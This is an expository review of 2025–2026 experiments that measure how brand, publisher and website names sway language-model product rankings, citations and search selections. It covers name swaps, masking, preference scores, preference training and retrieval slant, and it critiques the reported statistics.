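Monaco and colleagues changed the names on one page and left four real rivals in place, whereas Chen and Koudas hid or revealed the names of all five products together. They assembled 60 packets, each with a real question about home internet or proposal-writing software, five product profiles of equal length, and an excerpt from an outside publisher about each product. A language model wrote the profiles from the companies' own websites. The researchers hid or revealed brand names and publisher names independently, which gave four versions of each packet. They showed each version twice in each of two orders to the small models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, and collected 1,920 answers.

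Each answer put exactly three products in its top three, so revealing the names could not raise every brand. The ratio of 2.1 given earlier for ChatGPT's model therefore compares how much each product's top-three rate changed, in either direction, with how much it changed between identical prompts. The ratio for Gemini's model was 3.3. For publisher names, the ratios were only 1.3 and 1.6.

These ratios include both chance variation and the effect of the names. If the two are independent, their squares add, so a ratio of 2.1 implies a name effect of √(2.1² − 1), or about 1.8 times the chance variation. Gemini's answers to identical prompts vary less, so a shift of the same size produces a higher ratio. Its higher ratio therefore does not mean that names affect it more.

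In the test described earlier, the researchers told the models in the prompt that the names were random, and rotated the names across the profiles. ChatGPT's model still put the same profile in its top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another, a spread of 41 points. The spread for Gemini's model was 18 points.

A known name can also lower a product's ranking. On ChatGPT's model, the top-three rate of Spectrum, a cable company, fell by 33 points when its name appeared. Google Fiber gained 12 points, and Loopio, a small software vendor, gained 16. Some of Google Fiber's gain may come from Spectrum's drop, because each product that leaves the top three makes room for another.

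Chen and Koudas suggest that the model ranked Spectrum lower because it associates the company with cable, while many of the questions were about fibre. For a shopper who wants fibre, that association could be useful information that the profile left out, or it could be outdated if the company now offers something else. The experiment shows that the name changed the ranking, but deciding whether the change was fair would require checking the association against the services Spectrum sells.

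### Swapping names inside search snippets

In a January 2026 study, Chen and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web access answer ranking questions and return the snippets it had used, which were short excerpts from live search results. They gave these snippets to the ordinary model to get a baseline ranking. Then they shuffled the snippets, added an instruction to use only the snippets, or swapped two names everywhere they appeared. Some questions were about popular entities, such as family SUVs, and others were about niche ones, such as family law firms in Toronto. The table shows how many positions the average item moved.

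| Entities | Shuffled snippets, normal prompt | Shuffled snippets, evidence-only prompt | Two names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 2.30 | 1.52 | 2.60 |
| Niche | 4.15 | 0.46 | 4.63 |

The researchers conclude that GPT-4o ranks popular entities mostly from its training and niche ones mostly from the snippets. The difference between the rows supports this, but the popular rankings were less stable than the conclusion suggests. Putting n items in random order moves each by (n² − 1)/(3n) positions on average, which is 3.3 positions for a list of ten, the length in the researchers' example questions. A movement of 2.30 is 70% of that. Two of the niche figures, 4.15 and 4.63, are above 3.3, so the niche lists may have been longer, or items that dropped out of a list may have inflated the average. Either would make the two rows hard to compare.

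The name swap has a similar problem. If a model follows its snippets perfectly and the experimenter exchanges the names of two random items in a list of ten, those two items change places and the other eight stay put. The two are 3.7 positions apart on average, so the average movement over the whole list is 2 × 3.7/10, or about 0.7. GPT-4o's popular rankings moved by 2.60, so most of the movement must have had another cause. The swap moved them only 0.30 positions more than shuffling alone, and the niche rankings only 0.48 more. A better measure would be whether each swapped name moved towards the other's former position.

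Swapping only the brand name can also make a snippet incoherent. If a snippet praises the Toyota RAV4, replacing "Toyota" with "Cadillac" produces a Cadillac RAV4, a car that doesn't exist. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports earlier research finding that incoherent substitutions signal to a model that a text is implausible, while models followed fluent passages that contradicted their memory 96% of the time. A model that ignores the swapped snippets may therefore be rejecting a bad edit. Monaco and colleagues reduced this problem by replacing product names along with the brand.

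The brands that GPT-4o added on its own are clearer evidence of memory. On average, 16% of the entities in its rankings appeared in none of the snippets. For SUVs, the share was 3% for Honda and 6% for Toyota, but 58% for Cadillac and 73% for Infiniti. The snippets usually covered Honda and Toyota, so the model could have taken those names from the snippets or from training, but Infiniti must usually have come from training.

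### Whether an instruction can remove the prior

With the evidence-only instruction, shuffling the snippets moved the niche rankings by 0.46 positions instead of 4.15. This stability could come from careful reading or from reliance on memory, because a model that ranked entirely from memory would not react to shuffling at all. The result therefore does not show that the instruction removed the model's prior. Careful reading is more likely for obscure law firms, since the model has little to remember about them, but both explanations are plausible for SUVs.

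Models do follow such instructions when they state facts. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, asked six models factual questions without giving them any facts. Their answers scored 0.299 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the prompt allowed them to use their own knowledge, and 0.035 when it told them to use only the facts provided. The instruction almost completely stopped them from stating what they remembered.

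A preference is harder to suppress, because it can affect a ranking without being stated. Forecasting provides a close parallel. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to predict events as if they knew nothing after 1 January 2023, although the outcomes of some events were probably in their training data. The models predicted those events better than ones that happened after their training, and the instruction closed only 48% of the gap. At least 98% of the models' explanations of their reasoning did not mention later events, but the forecasts still benefited from knowledge of the outcomes.

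In the brand experiments, too, the names changed the rankings, even though Chen and Koudas told their models to use only the information in the message. An evidence-only prompt helps keep brands that no document mentions out of an answer, but it does not make the model treat the named brands as unknown. An experimenter can find out how much of the prior remains by swapping the names while keeping the instruction in place.

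### One known brand among nine invented ones

The most one-sided result comes from *Incumbent Advantage*. Chu and Hou listed ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. They generated the invented names with a language model and removed any that returned more than 100 Google results or that the tested models recognised. Every product had the same ingredients and price, a 4.5-star rating and 5,000 reviews. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to recommend one product to a 25-year-old programmer with oily skin. If the name made no difference, the real brand would have won about 10% of the time, but it won all 670 valid trials, in both English and Chinese. Anker and Duracell also won every valid trial against invented makers of charging cables and batteries.

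The researchers then offered two products at a time and gave the invented brand a small advantage in one respect. With identical ratings, it won 6.0% of the contests. With the smallest advantage they tested, about 0.1 stars, it won 64.3%. They drew a straight line between these points and estimated that it would win half the time with an advantage of 0.075 stars:

0.1 × (50 − 6.0) / (64.3 − 6.0) ≈ 0.075.

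No trial used a difference of 0.075 stars, and the true relationship may not be a straight line. If the models just choose the higher number, an advantage of 0.01 stars might have worked as well. The average also combines very different results across models. With the smallest rating advantage, the invented brand won 92% of contests on GPT, 83% on Gemini and 22% on Claude. On Claude, its share levelled off at 42.5% as the advantage grew, so it did not win half the contests at any advantage tested.

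Chu and Hou's tie-breaker account describes GPT and Gemini well in these trials, but Claude often preferred the known name even when the ratings were not tied. Chu and Hou also argue that the models were not simply avoiding unknown names, because a strong bias against those names would have required a larger advantage to overcome. But a weak bias would also decide every tie. Since all nine rivals were invented, the experiment cannot separate a preference for CeraVe from a slight bias against unfamiliar brands.

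### Why the name explains only 1.2% of the variance

In their last test of brand names, Chu and Hou varied the brand, the product's quality and its position in the list over 14,395 trials. Quality explained 82.4% of the variance in rank and the brand name only 1.2%. The second figure looks like proof that names hardly matter, but it depends on the range of quality the researchers chose. The average ranks out of ten show why:

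| Quality | Real brand | Invented brand |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medium | 1.50 | 5.62 |
| Low | 9.61 | 9.98 |

High-quality products ranked first and low-quality ones ranked almost last, whatever their names. The name could affect rank only at medium quality, where it made a difference of about four positions. Averaged over the three quality levels, the gap between real and invented brands was 1.5 positions.

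If a share p of the products has a real name, and a real name raises a product by d positions on average, the name contributes p(1 − p)d² to the variance. With one real product in ten and d = 1.5, this is 0.1 × 0.9 × 1.5², or about 0.2. The same averages give about 13.3 for quality, because quality moves products from one end of the list to the other. The ratio of 0.2 to 13.3 is close to the reported ratio of 1.2 to 82.4.

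If the experiment had included only medium-quality products, quality would have explained none of the variance. The name would have contributed 0.1 × 0.9 × 4.12², or about 1.5, more than seven times as much as before, with no change in the models' preference for known brands. The 1.2% share therefore applies to a market in which most products are obviously excellent or obviously poor. It could be far larger in a market of similar moisturisers.

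### How a total win fits with half a position

A known brand name won every trial in one experiment and gained less than half a position in another. A simple model can produce both results. Suppose an assistant scores each product on its description and adds a small bonus if it recognises the brand. When ten descriptions are identical, the product with the bonus always wins, however small the bonus is. On real product pages, the scores differ, so the bonus changes the order only when it is larger than the gap between the product and a higher-scoring rival.

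Asking for a single recommendation instead of a ranking widens the gap. With a single recommendation, a slight preference and an overwhelming one both produce 100%, while a ranking also records small movements. If the products are identical, a brand should rank above each rival half the time. A brand that always comes first ranks above each rival every time, a gain of 50 points out of 100. On the same scale, the true names in the Italian experiment gained about 11 points. That experiment's target page had also been chosen because it usually ranked near the middle, where moving up one place often doesn't change the first recommendation.

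The studies also used different rivals: Chu and Hou placed one familiar brand among nine unknown ones, while Monaco and colleagues placed one unknown brand among four familiar ones. In the second study, a page lost 0.44 positions when its brand was the only unknown one. A real brand competing against four other real brands gains no such advantage from being familiar, because its rivals are familiar too.

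The profiles of Chen and Koudas show where the bonus model is too simple. A single bonus for recognition would never lower a brand, but Spectrum's name did. Each name seems to add its own positive or negative amount, depending on what the model associates with the brand and what the shopper asks for. Averaging these amounts over many brands may therefore give a small net effect even when individual companies gain or lose a lot.

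### When the text gives the brand away

Masking worked better for some models and products than for others. After Monaco and colleagues removed the names from their target pages, the models still recognised the brand 38% of the time on average, as mentioned earlier. Gemini identified the brand in 65% of its answers and DeepSeek in 14%. The models recognised an electric bike from Trek 92% of the time, but never recognised Allianz Direct's car insurance.

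Recognition was almost unrelated to the total gain from the true names, but it did matter for the product name. Restoring the real product name gained 0.24 positions on the 13 pages that the models recognised most often, and only 0.03 on the other 11. One possible reason is that a model that recognises a page as The Ordinary's also detects that the serum has the wrong name. The invented name would then lower the page's rank both because it looks like a mistake and because it is unfamiliar.

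The models' answers gave no sign of this, since none mentioned the original brand when the page carried another name. An experimenter therefore cannot rely on answers to detect a leak and has to test for recognition separately.

Finance researchers have a stricter procedure for masked company documents. In *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025), they ask a language model to identify the firm, its industry and the date from each masked text, using all its knowledge and any clues. They accept the text only if the model identifies neither the firm nor the date, and otherwise process it further. A brand experiment could use the same rule, and both of The Ordinary's pages would fail it.

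Passing the test may require removing information that a shopper needs. If a patented ingredient identifies a moisturiser, deleting it also removes a possible reason to buy the product, so the masked page no longer has the same content as the original. An experimenter can instead keep the ingredient and report results separately for pages that the models do and do not recognise.

### What fixed sources leave out

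A fixed-source test starts after the search has already found a page for every brand. Monaco and colleagues used target pages only from brands that the engines already mentioned, and required the models to rank all five pages. A live assistant can leave a brand out, and its search may never find the brand's page. In Chu and Hou's small retrieval pipeline, the known brand lost every recommendation when its description did not reach the model.

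The tests also give each brand a similar amount of text. On the web, a famous brand may have thousands of reviews and comparison articles, while a new one has only its own website. Equalising the text is necessary to isolate the effect of the name, but it removes much of the advantage famous brands get from retrieval. Fixing the sources also removes the model's own search queries, which can favour brands it already knows. A famous name can therefore have a small effect in a fixed-source test even if the brand has a large advantage in the finished assistant.

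An invented brand is also an imperfect substitute for a new company. Kervino has no customers or press coverage, and its web address does not exist. A real company founded last month might have all three, and an assistant with search could use them to check the company's claims. The 0.44 positions measure how a model treats an unknown name when it cannot look the name up.

Assistants with web search sometimes do not use it. Parikh gave Claude Opus 5.5 web search and asked it to recommend and then pick a brand in each of the 42 categories. It never searched, so retrieved sources could not have influenced its picks.

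## Changing the name of the website or publisher

Suppose an assistant that recommends hotels links to Booking.com far more often than to Expedia. The search engine may have returned more pages from Booking.com or put them first. Or the model may have read equally good listings from both websites and chosen Booking.com's because of the name. That would be parametric bias, but someone who saw only the links would probably mistake it for retrieval-layer bias.

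Swapping names can separate these explanations, as it did for brands. In a label swap, the experimenter gives the model one listing from each website, with the web addresses swapped and the text unchanged. If the model's choice follows the address, the model is responding to the website's name rather than the text.

### Matching results in live searches

In October 2026, Song and colleagues measured this preference in live searches before testing it with swaps. They gave 12 models 4,822 requests: 1,500 for products, 786 for places to stay and 2,536 for research papers. Each model acted as an agent, writing its own queries for a search service that returned up to ten results. It received each result's title, web address and a short excerpt, but could not open the pages. It then selected any number of results to show the user.

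An assistant can select a website more often because its items are better or because they appear higher in the list. To control for quality, the researchers had another model check each result against the user's requirements, such as a machine-washable shirt for under $50. They gave this model the title and excerpt with website names removed, and its judgments matched those of human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other. The researchers then paired results from different websites only if they met exactly the same requirements.

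To control for position, the researchers showed each list repeatedly, moving every result along by one place each time. A list of nine results appeared in nine orders, and each result appeared once in every position. If a Walmart shirt and an eBay shirt met the same requirements, the researchers checked whether the agent selected each one when it was third, and did the same for every other position.

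### A score for each website

A simple average of these comparisons would depend on a website's rivals, so a shop that mostly competed with unpopular websites would look better than it was. Song and colleagues therefore used the Bradley–Terry model, which Chen and Koudas also used to score internet providers. They added a term for ties, because an agent could select both results or neither. If websites A and B have strengths s_A and s_B, the chance that the agent selects only A's result is

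P(only A) = s_A / (s_A + s_B + ν√(s_A s_B)),

where ν is larger when ties are more common. The average website has a strength of 1. A website's preference score is the chance that the agent selects only its result, minus the chance that it selects only the average website's:

τ = (s − 1) / (s + 1 + ν√s).

If ν is 2 and a website has a strength of 1.5, its score is 0.5 / (2.5 + 2 × 1.22), or about 0.10. The agent would select the website's results 10 percentage points more often than equally suitable results from the average website.

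Every model preferred some websites and avoided others in all three kinds of search. For the four most common websites in each kind, 110 of the 144 combinations of model and website had a score significantly different from zero. The median score was +15 points for preferred websites and −18 for avoided ones. The models tended to favor the same websites, even over others of the same type. All 12 preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target. Ten preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia. GPT-5.4 nano avoided Amazon, which the other 11 preferred.

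A website could appear often in the search results and still score poorly. In the hotel searches, 6.5% of the results came from Facebook and 3.5% from Booking.com, but Facebook's scores ranged from −19 to −52 points. An auditor who looked only at the final selections might have concluded that the search rarely found Facebook pages.

### When the worse result wins

The researchers also paired results that differed by one requirement and counted the comparisons in which the agent selected exactly one. When the worse result came from a preferred website and the better one from an avoided website, the agent selected the worse result 68% of the time (the median across models and kinds of search). This fell to 2% when the better result came from the preferred website. For two websites that the model neither clearly preferred nor avoided, it was 19%.

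Some of the gap between 68% and 2% is reasonable. The judge checked only the requirements in the request, and a page can meet those and still be of little use. Of the 20 most common websites in the shopping searches, most models avoided six: YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit, Yahoo and Instagram. None of these is mainly a shop. A Reddit thread about a shirt may mention everything the user asked for, but the user probably can't buy the shirt there, so it may be sensible for an agent to choose a Walmart page that misses one requirement.

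Avoided websites also affected the outcome more than preferred ones. In shopping searches, for example, GLM-5.3 Flash chose the worse result 84% of the time when it came from a neutral website and the better one came from an avoided website. It chose the worse result only 32% of the time when that result came from a preferred website and the better one came from a neutral website.

### Hiding and swapping web addresses

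To find out how much the website's name contributed, Song and colleagues gave 11 of the models the same saved results with the web addresses and website names hidden. They then restored the addresses, and then the names in the text. Restoring both raised the average score of preferred websites by 5.8 points and lowered that of avoided websites by 5.9. In nine models, restoring the address alone caused more than 80% of this change.

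The names therefore widened the gap between preferred and avoided websites by 11.7 points. For the most common websites, the typical gap in live search was 33 points, from +15 to −18. If that gap is representative, visible names account for roughly a third of the preference. The rest may come from real differences between the results, or from text that still identifies the website. With the website's name removed, one eBay listing in the study still read "New with tags" and included an item number.

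Swapping the addresses gives more direct evidence. The researchers paired a result from a preferred website with one from an avoided website, both meeting the same requirements. They masked website names in the text and showed each pair with the true addresses and with the addresses swapped, in both orders. The model had to choose one result. The table shows how many percentage points more often it chose a result under a preferred website's address than under an avoided one's.

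| Model | Products | Places to stay | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 19.2 | 24.1 | 18.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.0 | 20.1 | 14.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26.5 | 11.8 | 9.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 38.5 | 13.3 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 43.7 | 8.6 | 15.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 14.9 | 21.4 |

Because the model chose exactly one of two results, the 27.0 for GPT-5.6 Luna means it chose the preferred address in 63.5% of cases and the avoided one in 36.5%. For Llama 4 Maverick, the split was 82% to 18%. The effect was positive for all 12 models in every kind of search, but it was not statistically significant for three models in the hotel searches. Gemini's hotel figure comes from only 15 pairs.

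The large effects for products need the same caution as the 68%. An address at youtube.com suggests that the page is a video, even if the excerpt describes a shirt, so a model that avoids it may be using the address to judge the type of page. Comparing shops avoids this problem. In a separate test with equally suitable products, Llama 3.1 8B chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress in 54–57% of cases. In the main swap, where the avoided websites included social networks, it chose the preferred address in 72%. The tests differ in other ways too (the model wrote out its reasoning only in the main swap), but a preference for one shop over another may be much weaker than the main results suggest.

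The effect of a name also depends on its role. Publisher names had only a small effect in Chen and Koudas's fixed-source test, where the publishers supplied excerpts about the products the model was ranking. In the swap, the model was choosing between the websites' own results.

### News stories under different names

News outlets often cover the same event, which makes it easier to compare them on equal content. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, from February 2026, tested 12 models, most of them small, from six companies. The researchers wrote pairs of news stories with the same content, attributed them to different outlets, and asked each model which story better met journalistic standards. They did the same with research papers from different journals and products on different shopping websites.

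If a model had no preference, every outlet would win about 50% of its comparisons. The outlets' win rates had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 mini and 8 for Qwen2.5 1.5B, a much smaller model. Larger models generally had stronger preferences.

Asking the models which sources they trusted would have led an auditor to greatly overestimate how much those opinions affected their choices. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 mini only the names of two outlets and asked which had higher standards, the standard deviation rose to 29 points, about the most that a perfectly consistent ranking can produce. For shopping websites, the standard deviation for GPT-4.1 nano was 24 points when it compared names and only 4 when it chose between products.

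The researchers then collected real articles about 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that groups news coverage by political leaning. For each event, a model chose among three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. The larger models' choices changed considerably when they could see the outlets' names, mostly in favor of left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the names, the choices shifted with them, and right-leaning articles were chosen more often under the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets. Without these swaps, an auditor could have mistaken a preference for certain outlets for a preference for left-leaning text.

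*Media Source Matters More Than Content* (Dai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applied the same swap to citations. The researchers took 1,340 events from 2024, each with one article from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet, and had GPT-4o write a question that both articles could answer. Five models then answered each question and had to cite one of the two articles. The researchers subtracted the number of right-leaning citations from the number of left-leaning ones and divided by the total. A result of 10% means that left-leaning outlets received 55 of every 100 citations.

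The last column of the table is half the difference between the results with true names and with swapped names. If the text contributes c points and the names contribute n, the result is c + n with true names and c − n with swapped names, so half the difference is n.

| Model | True names | No names | Swapped names | Effect of the names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6.8 | 2.1 | −0.7 | 3.8 |
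| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7 | 1.4 | −4.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.0 | 1.2 | −2.8 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.6 | 4.1 | −3.3 | 7.0 |

The names influenced every model, but the paper's title does not fit GPT-4o. By the same calculation, the text contributed about 5.9 points to GPT-4o's result and the names only 3.2. GPT-4o still cited more left-leaning articles after the swap, so something in the articles themselves must have affected which ones it cited.

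Dai and colleagues also ran the test on six retrievers, which scored the same articles for relevance to each question. With true names, the retrievers' results ranged from −2.8 to 1.6, and swapping the names changed them by less than 2 points. The outlet preference in this experiment therefore came mostly from the language models. Commercial search engines may differ because they can also rank websites by reputation, which these retrievers did not do.

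The preference also depended on the question. The researchers wrote another set of questions using only the right-leaning articles. On these, the names of right-leaning outlets made GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B more likely to cite those outlets, the reverse of the usual effect. A single bias score for each outlet would not show that the effect changes with the question.

### Telling the model to ignore the source

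In the AllSides experiment, telling models not to favour particular sources had little effect, and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* used a prompt that told models not to be "swayed by your preconceived notions about certain news sources" and to judge only the quality of the article.

Dai and colleagues got a similar result with two prompts. One asked for unbiased answers and citations, and the other also told the model to analyse each article's possible political bias before answering. Both prompts increased the share of citations to left-leaning outlets in nearly all cases. One possible reason is that a model told to be unbiased selects the outlet it rates as least biased, and so relies even more on the outlet's name.

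Song and colleagues tested two instructions on five models in shopping tasks where the result did not include a price. Telling the models that a website's address was unrelated to the product's price changed the preferred website's share of choices by no more than 1.3 points. Telling them that the avoided retailer usually had low prices reduced that share by 7 to 23 points. The second instruction worked by changing the model's assumptions about the retailers. The new assumptions could be false, and whoever writes the prompt must already know which retailer the model avoids.

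Models also respond well to prompts that tell them what to look for. In another experiment from *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, GPT-4.1 nano chose between Amazon sellers offering the same product. It picked the cheapest offer in 48% of cases without guidance and in 70% when the prompt told it to focus on price. A hotel assistant might therefore do better if told to compare price and location than if told to ignore the booking website.

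Prompts found by trial and error may work better than ones written by hand. *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an automated search found prompts that reduced the effect of outlet names. But its tasks were summarising articles and predicting their political leaning, so the result may not carry over to choosing which article to cite.

Removing the names altogether is more reliable, but it removes useful information. Dai and colleagues point out that an outlet's name helps distinguish established journalism from unverified pages. Without it, a model might cite a well-written fabrication.

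### Creating a preference through training

Swapping the name can show that a preference is in the model, but not how it got there. Song and colleagues tested one possible origin, preference training, by using direct preference optimisation to create a preference in Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Tulu 3 8B.

Each of the 5,000 training pairs contained two real products for the same shopping request, one of which met one more requirement than the other. The correct answer was always this product. The researchers replaced the original website names with two invented ones, such as Kelto and Varnis. Kelto's name was on the better product in 50% of pairs in one version of the training data, 80% in another and 20% in the third. The products and correct answers were the same in all three versions.

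The researchers then tested the models on new pairs in which both products met the same requirements. They repeated the experiment with two more pairs of invented websites and averaged the results:

| How often the website had the better product in training | How often the model chose it between equal products |
|---|---|
| 50% | 49–51% |
| 80% | 70–75% |
| 20% | 24–29% |

The models learned to prefer Kelto because its name usually accompanied the better product in the training data, which made the name useful evidence. No one rewarded them for choosing Kelto itself, but they kept preferring it when its name no longer accompanied the better product.

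The same method removed an existing preference. Before training, the three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress in 54–63% of equal pairs. After training in which Amazon had the better product half the time, they chose it in 50–52%. When Amazon had the better product in only 20% of training pairs, they chose it in 18–25%, reversing the preference.

These experiments show that preference training can create a website preference even when every training example rewards the better product, but they do not establish that deployed models acquired theirs this way. Each experiment used only two websites, and a website's name appeared in every training example, whereas a real developer's data covers many tasks and may seldom mention where a product came from. Song and colleagues say they do not know what the deployed models' training data contained.

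Some of the preference must have come from elsewhere. These experiments used a version of Tulu released before its developer's preference training, and it already chose Amazon in 58–63% of pairs. It must have learned this from its original training text or from the example answers used to teach it to follow instructions. Later training can still change such preferences. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* reports that two models built from the same base model had markedly different source preferences after they were trained differently.

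How often a name appears in the training text does not seem to explain the preferences either. The same researchers searched ten large collections of training text for documents that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared in many such documents, more than CNN or the BBC, but the models ranked it low and the other two high. However, the counts do not distinguish documents that praise an outlet's standards from those that criticize them.

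### When it is reasonable to trust a source

As with brands, a source's name can be evidence of quality. For example, a respected medical journal has reviewers who check things that a paper's abstract leaves out, so a model that prefers the journal's papers may be using its training well.

Some of the results support this defence. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, models chose papers attributed to the New England Journal of Medicine in 96% of comparisons about health, but in only 19% of comparisons about computer vision. They chose Best Buy in 97% of comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries. A model that just favoured famous names would not have made these distinctions. Song and colleagues also found that results from the websites models preferred tended to meet more of the user's requirements. Among the 20 most common websites for each model, this correlation was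 0.78 for products, 0.60 for places to stay and 0.68 for research papers.

Models also distinguish between kinds of source when they recognise none of the names. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models contradictory claims about fictional people, places and products, attributed to invented sources. The models generally believed government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. Most people would probably also consider a civil registry more reliable than a random username about someone's date of birth.

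But the models did not weigh the evidence carefully. Schuster and colleagues could reverse these preferences just by repeating the claim from the less credible source, although repetition adds no evidence. All 13 models also tended to favor claims from the invented newspaper with the larger circulation, so popularity bias can affect publishers that a model has never encountered. In the journalism tests, stating an outlet's age could have a different effect from stating the year it was founded, even though the two are equivalent.

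One way to test whether a model uses a name as evidence is to supply the information that the name stands in for. Song and colleagues noticed that agents sometimes justified their choices by guessing at prices. One agent, asked to find a shirt for under $50, saw two results without prices and chose Walmart's over eBay's on the grounds that Walmart was likely to be cheap. That guess is reasonable, but it should stop affecting the choice once both prices are shown. The researchers therefore added the same suitable price to both products and measured how often five models chose the preferred website.

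| Model | Price missing | Same price on both | Share of the preference removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 6% |

The last column shows the fall relative to the original excess over 50%. Guesses about price account for most of Tulu's preference but almost none of Qwen's, so complete product information would remove much of the problem for Tulu. Qwen may have been guessing about something else, such as delivery or whether the page was a shop, or it may have favoured the name regardless of the product information it had. To find out, an experimenter could use only shops, add the same delivery time, return policy and stock level to both results, and measure how far the preference fell from 93.6%.

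## Changing the retriever, the reranker or the documents while the model stays fixed

To measure the effect of retrieval, the experimenter keeps the model and the question fixed and changes what the search supplies. This reverses the name swap, which keeps the documents fixed to measure what the model adds. If a model recommends a moisturiser in 70% of its answers from one source set and in 40% from another, the sources account for the 30-point difference. In the earlier notation, this difference is M(1,S) − M(1,S′).

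An experimenter can change the collection of documents, the retriever that finds candidates in it, or the reranker that orders them. A cut-off then limits how many documents the model reads. The search queries, like the model, have to stay fixed, because an assistant that writes its own queries may search for something else if its first results change.

These tests require control of the whole search system, so researchers mostly run them on their own small pipelines. Several of the best-controlled tests measure social or political slant rather than brand favouritism.

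### A slanted collection

*Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, from February 2025, concerns social groups, not brands. The researchers gathered 64,142 sentences about gender, age, race and religion and treated each as a document. Each stereotype, such as "women don't know how to drive", had a matching anti-stereotype, in this case the same statement about men. The researchers could therefore let a model search only the stereotypes, only the anti-stereotypes, or the full collection. The model received the ten sentences closest in meaning to each question.

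Many questions could not be answered from the information given. In one, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model has to identify which of them was the secretary. The correct answer is "unknown". The bias score is the percentage of answers that follow the stereotype minus the percentage that go against it. The table shows the gender scores on these unanswerable questions.

| Model | No documents | Stereotypes | Full collection | Anti-stereotypes |
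|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.2 | 14.5 | 11.3 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.7 | 14.7 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Mistral 7B | −2.8 | 6.3 | 0.7 | −10.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.0 | 24.0 | 15.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −0.5 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| o4-mini | 2.1 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 4.8 |

All 16 models in the study scored higher when they searched the stereotypes. The paper also states that every model scored lower when it searched the anti-stereotypes, but its figures show this for only 13. The scores of the other three, which are the last three in the table, rose by amounts within the margin of error.

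Comparing the two slanted collections with each other is more informative than comparing either with no documents, because the model then reads ten sentences in both conditions. The gap is 4.9 points for o4-mini and 10 to 17 points for the other five models. Both collections raised o4-mini's score above its level without documents, perhaps because a sentence that reverses a gender stereotype still mentions gender. With the full collection, about half of the retrieved sentences were stereotypes, and each of the six models scored within three points of the midpoint between its scores with the two slanted collections.

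These effect sizes are weak evidence of how large the effects would be for brands, because the documents were single, openly prejudiced sentences, while a search for moisturisers returns long pages that often contradict each other. The design is easier to apply to brands, since an experimenter could write a collection of reviews that favour brand A, swap the names to make a second collection that favours brand B, and mix the two in various proportions.

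On average, the collection had much less influence when the question contained enough information to answer it. This result may carry over, in which case slanted reviews would matter most when the facts about two moisturisers do not show which is better. That is also when the brand name had its largest effect in Chu and Hou's experiments.

### Replacing the retriever

The same researchers kept the full collection and compared three retrievers: a keyword search, an index built on OpenAI's embeddings, and Contriever, an open embedding model. GPT-3.5 scored 17.4 with the keyword search, 11.3 with OpenAI's embeddings and 9.8 with Contriever. Yet the keyword search returned the smallest share of stereotypes, 46%, and Contriever the largest, 59%. The keyword search also gave the highest score on three of the other four models, but on Qwen2.5 7B the retrievers differed by less than one point.

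The number of slanted documents therefore does not determine how far they shift the answer. The keyword search may have found sentences that shared more words with the question, which could make them easier for the model to apply. An auditor who only counts the retrieved pages that favour a moisturiser could misjudge how much those pages affect the answer.

Retrievers can also rank documents higher for features unrelated to their quality. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) found that embedding-based retrievers gave higher scores to documents that repeated a name, mentioned it early or matched the query's exact spelling. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) examined 13 retrievers and traced a preference for machine-written text to the common practice of training retrievers on examples of relevant passages. A company might therefore gain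 visibility by having a language model rewrite its product page. Monaco and colleagues found almost no benefit from rewritten pages, but their models already had the pages, so the test could not detect an advantage in retrieval.

### Adjusting one retriever by degrees

Two retrievers differ in many ways besides their slant, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of slant. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, avoided this problem by making many versions of a single embedder, the component that turns queries and documents into lists of numbers. They trained it to place questions closer to documents about women and further from documents about men. For political questions, they trained it to favor conservative documents over liberal ones in the same way. By varying the amount of training, they made 60 versions for each topic. They then connected 20 of the versions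 for each topic, spread evenly from one slant to the other, to six language models.

Each model read the one document that the embedder ranked closest to the question. It then named a person, such as a famous athlete, or chose between a liberal and a conservative answer. The researchers scored both documents and answers from −1, if all were male or liberal, to 1, if all were female or conservative. They describe the relationship as

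R_b = s × E_b + L_b + ε,

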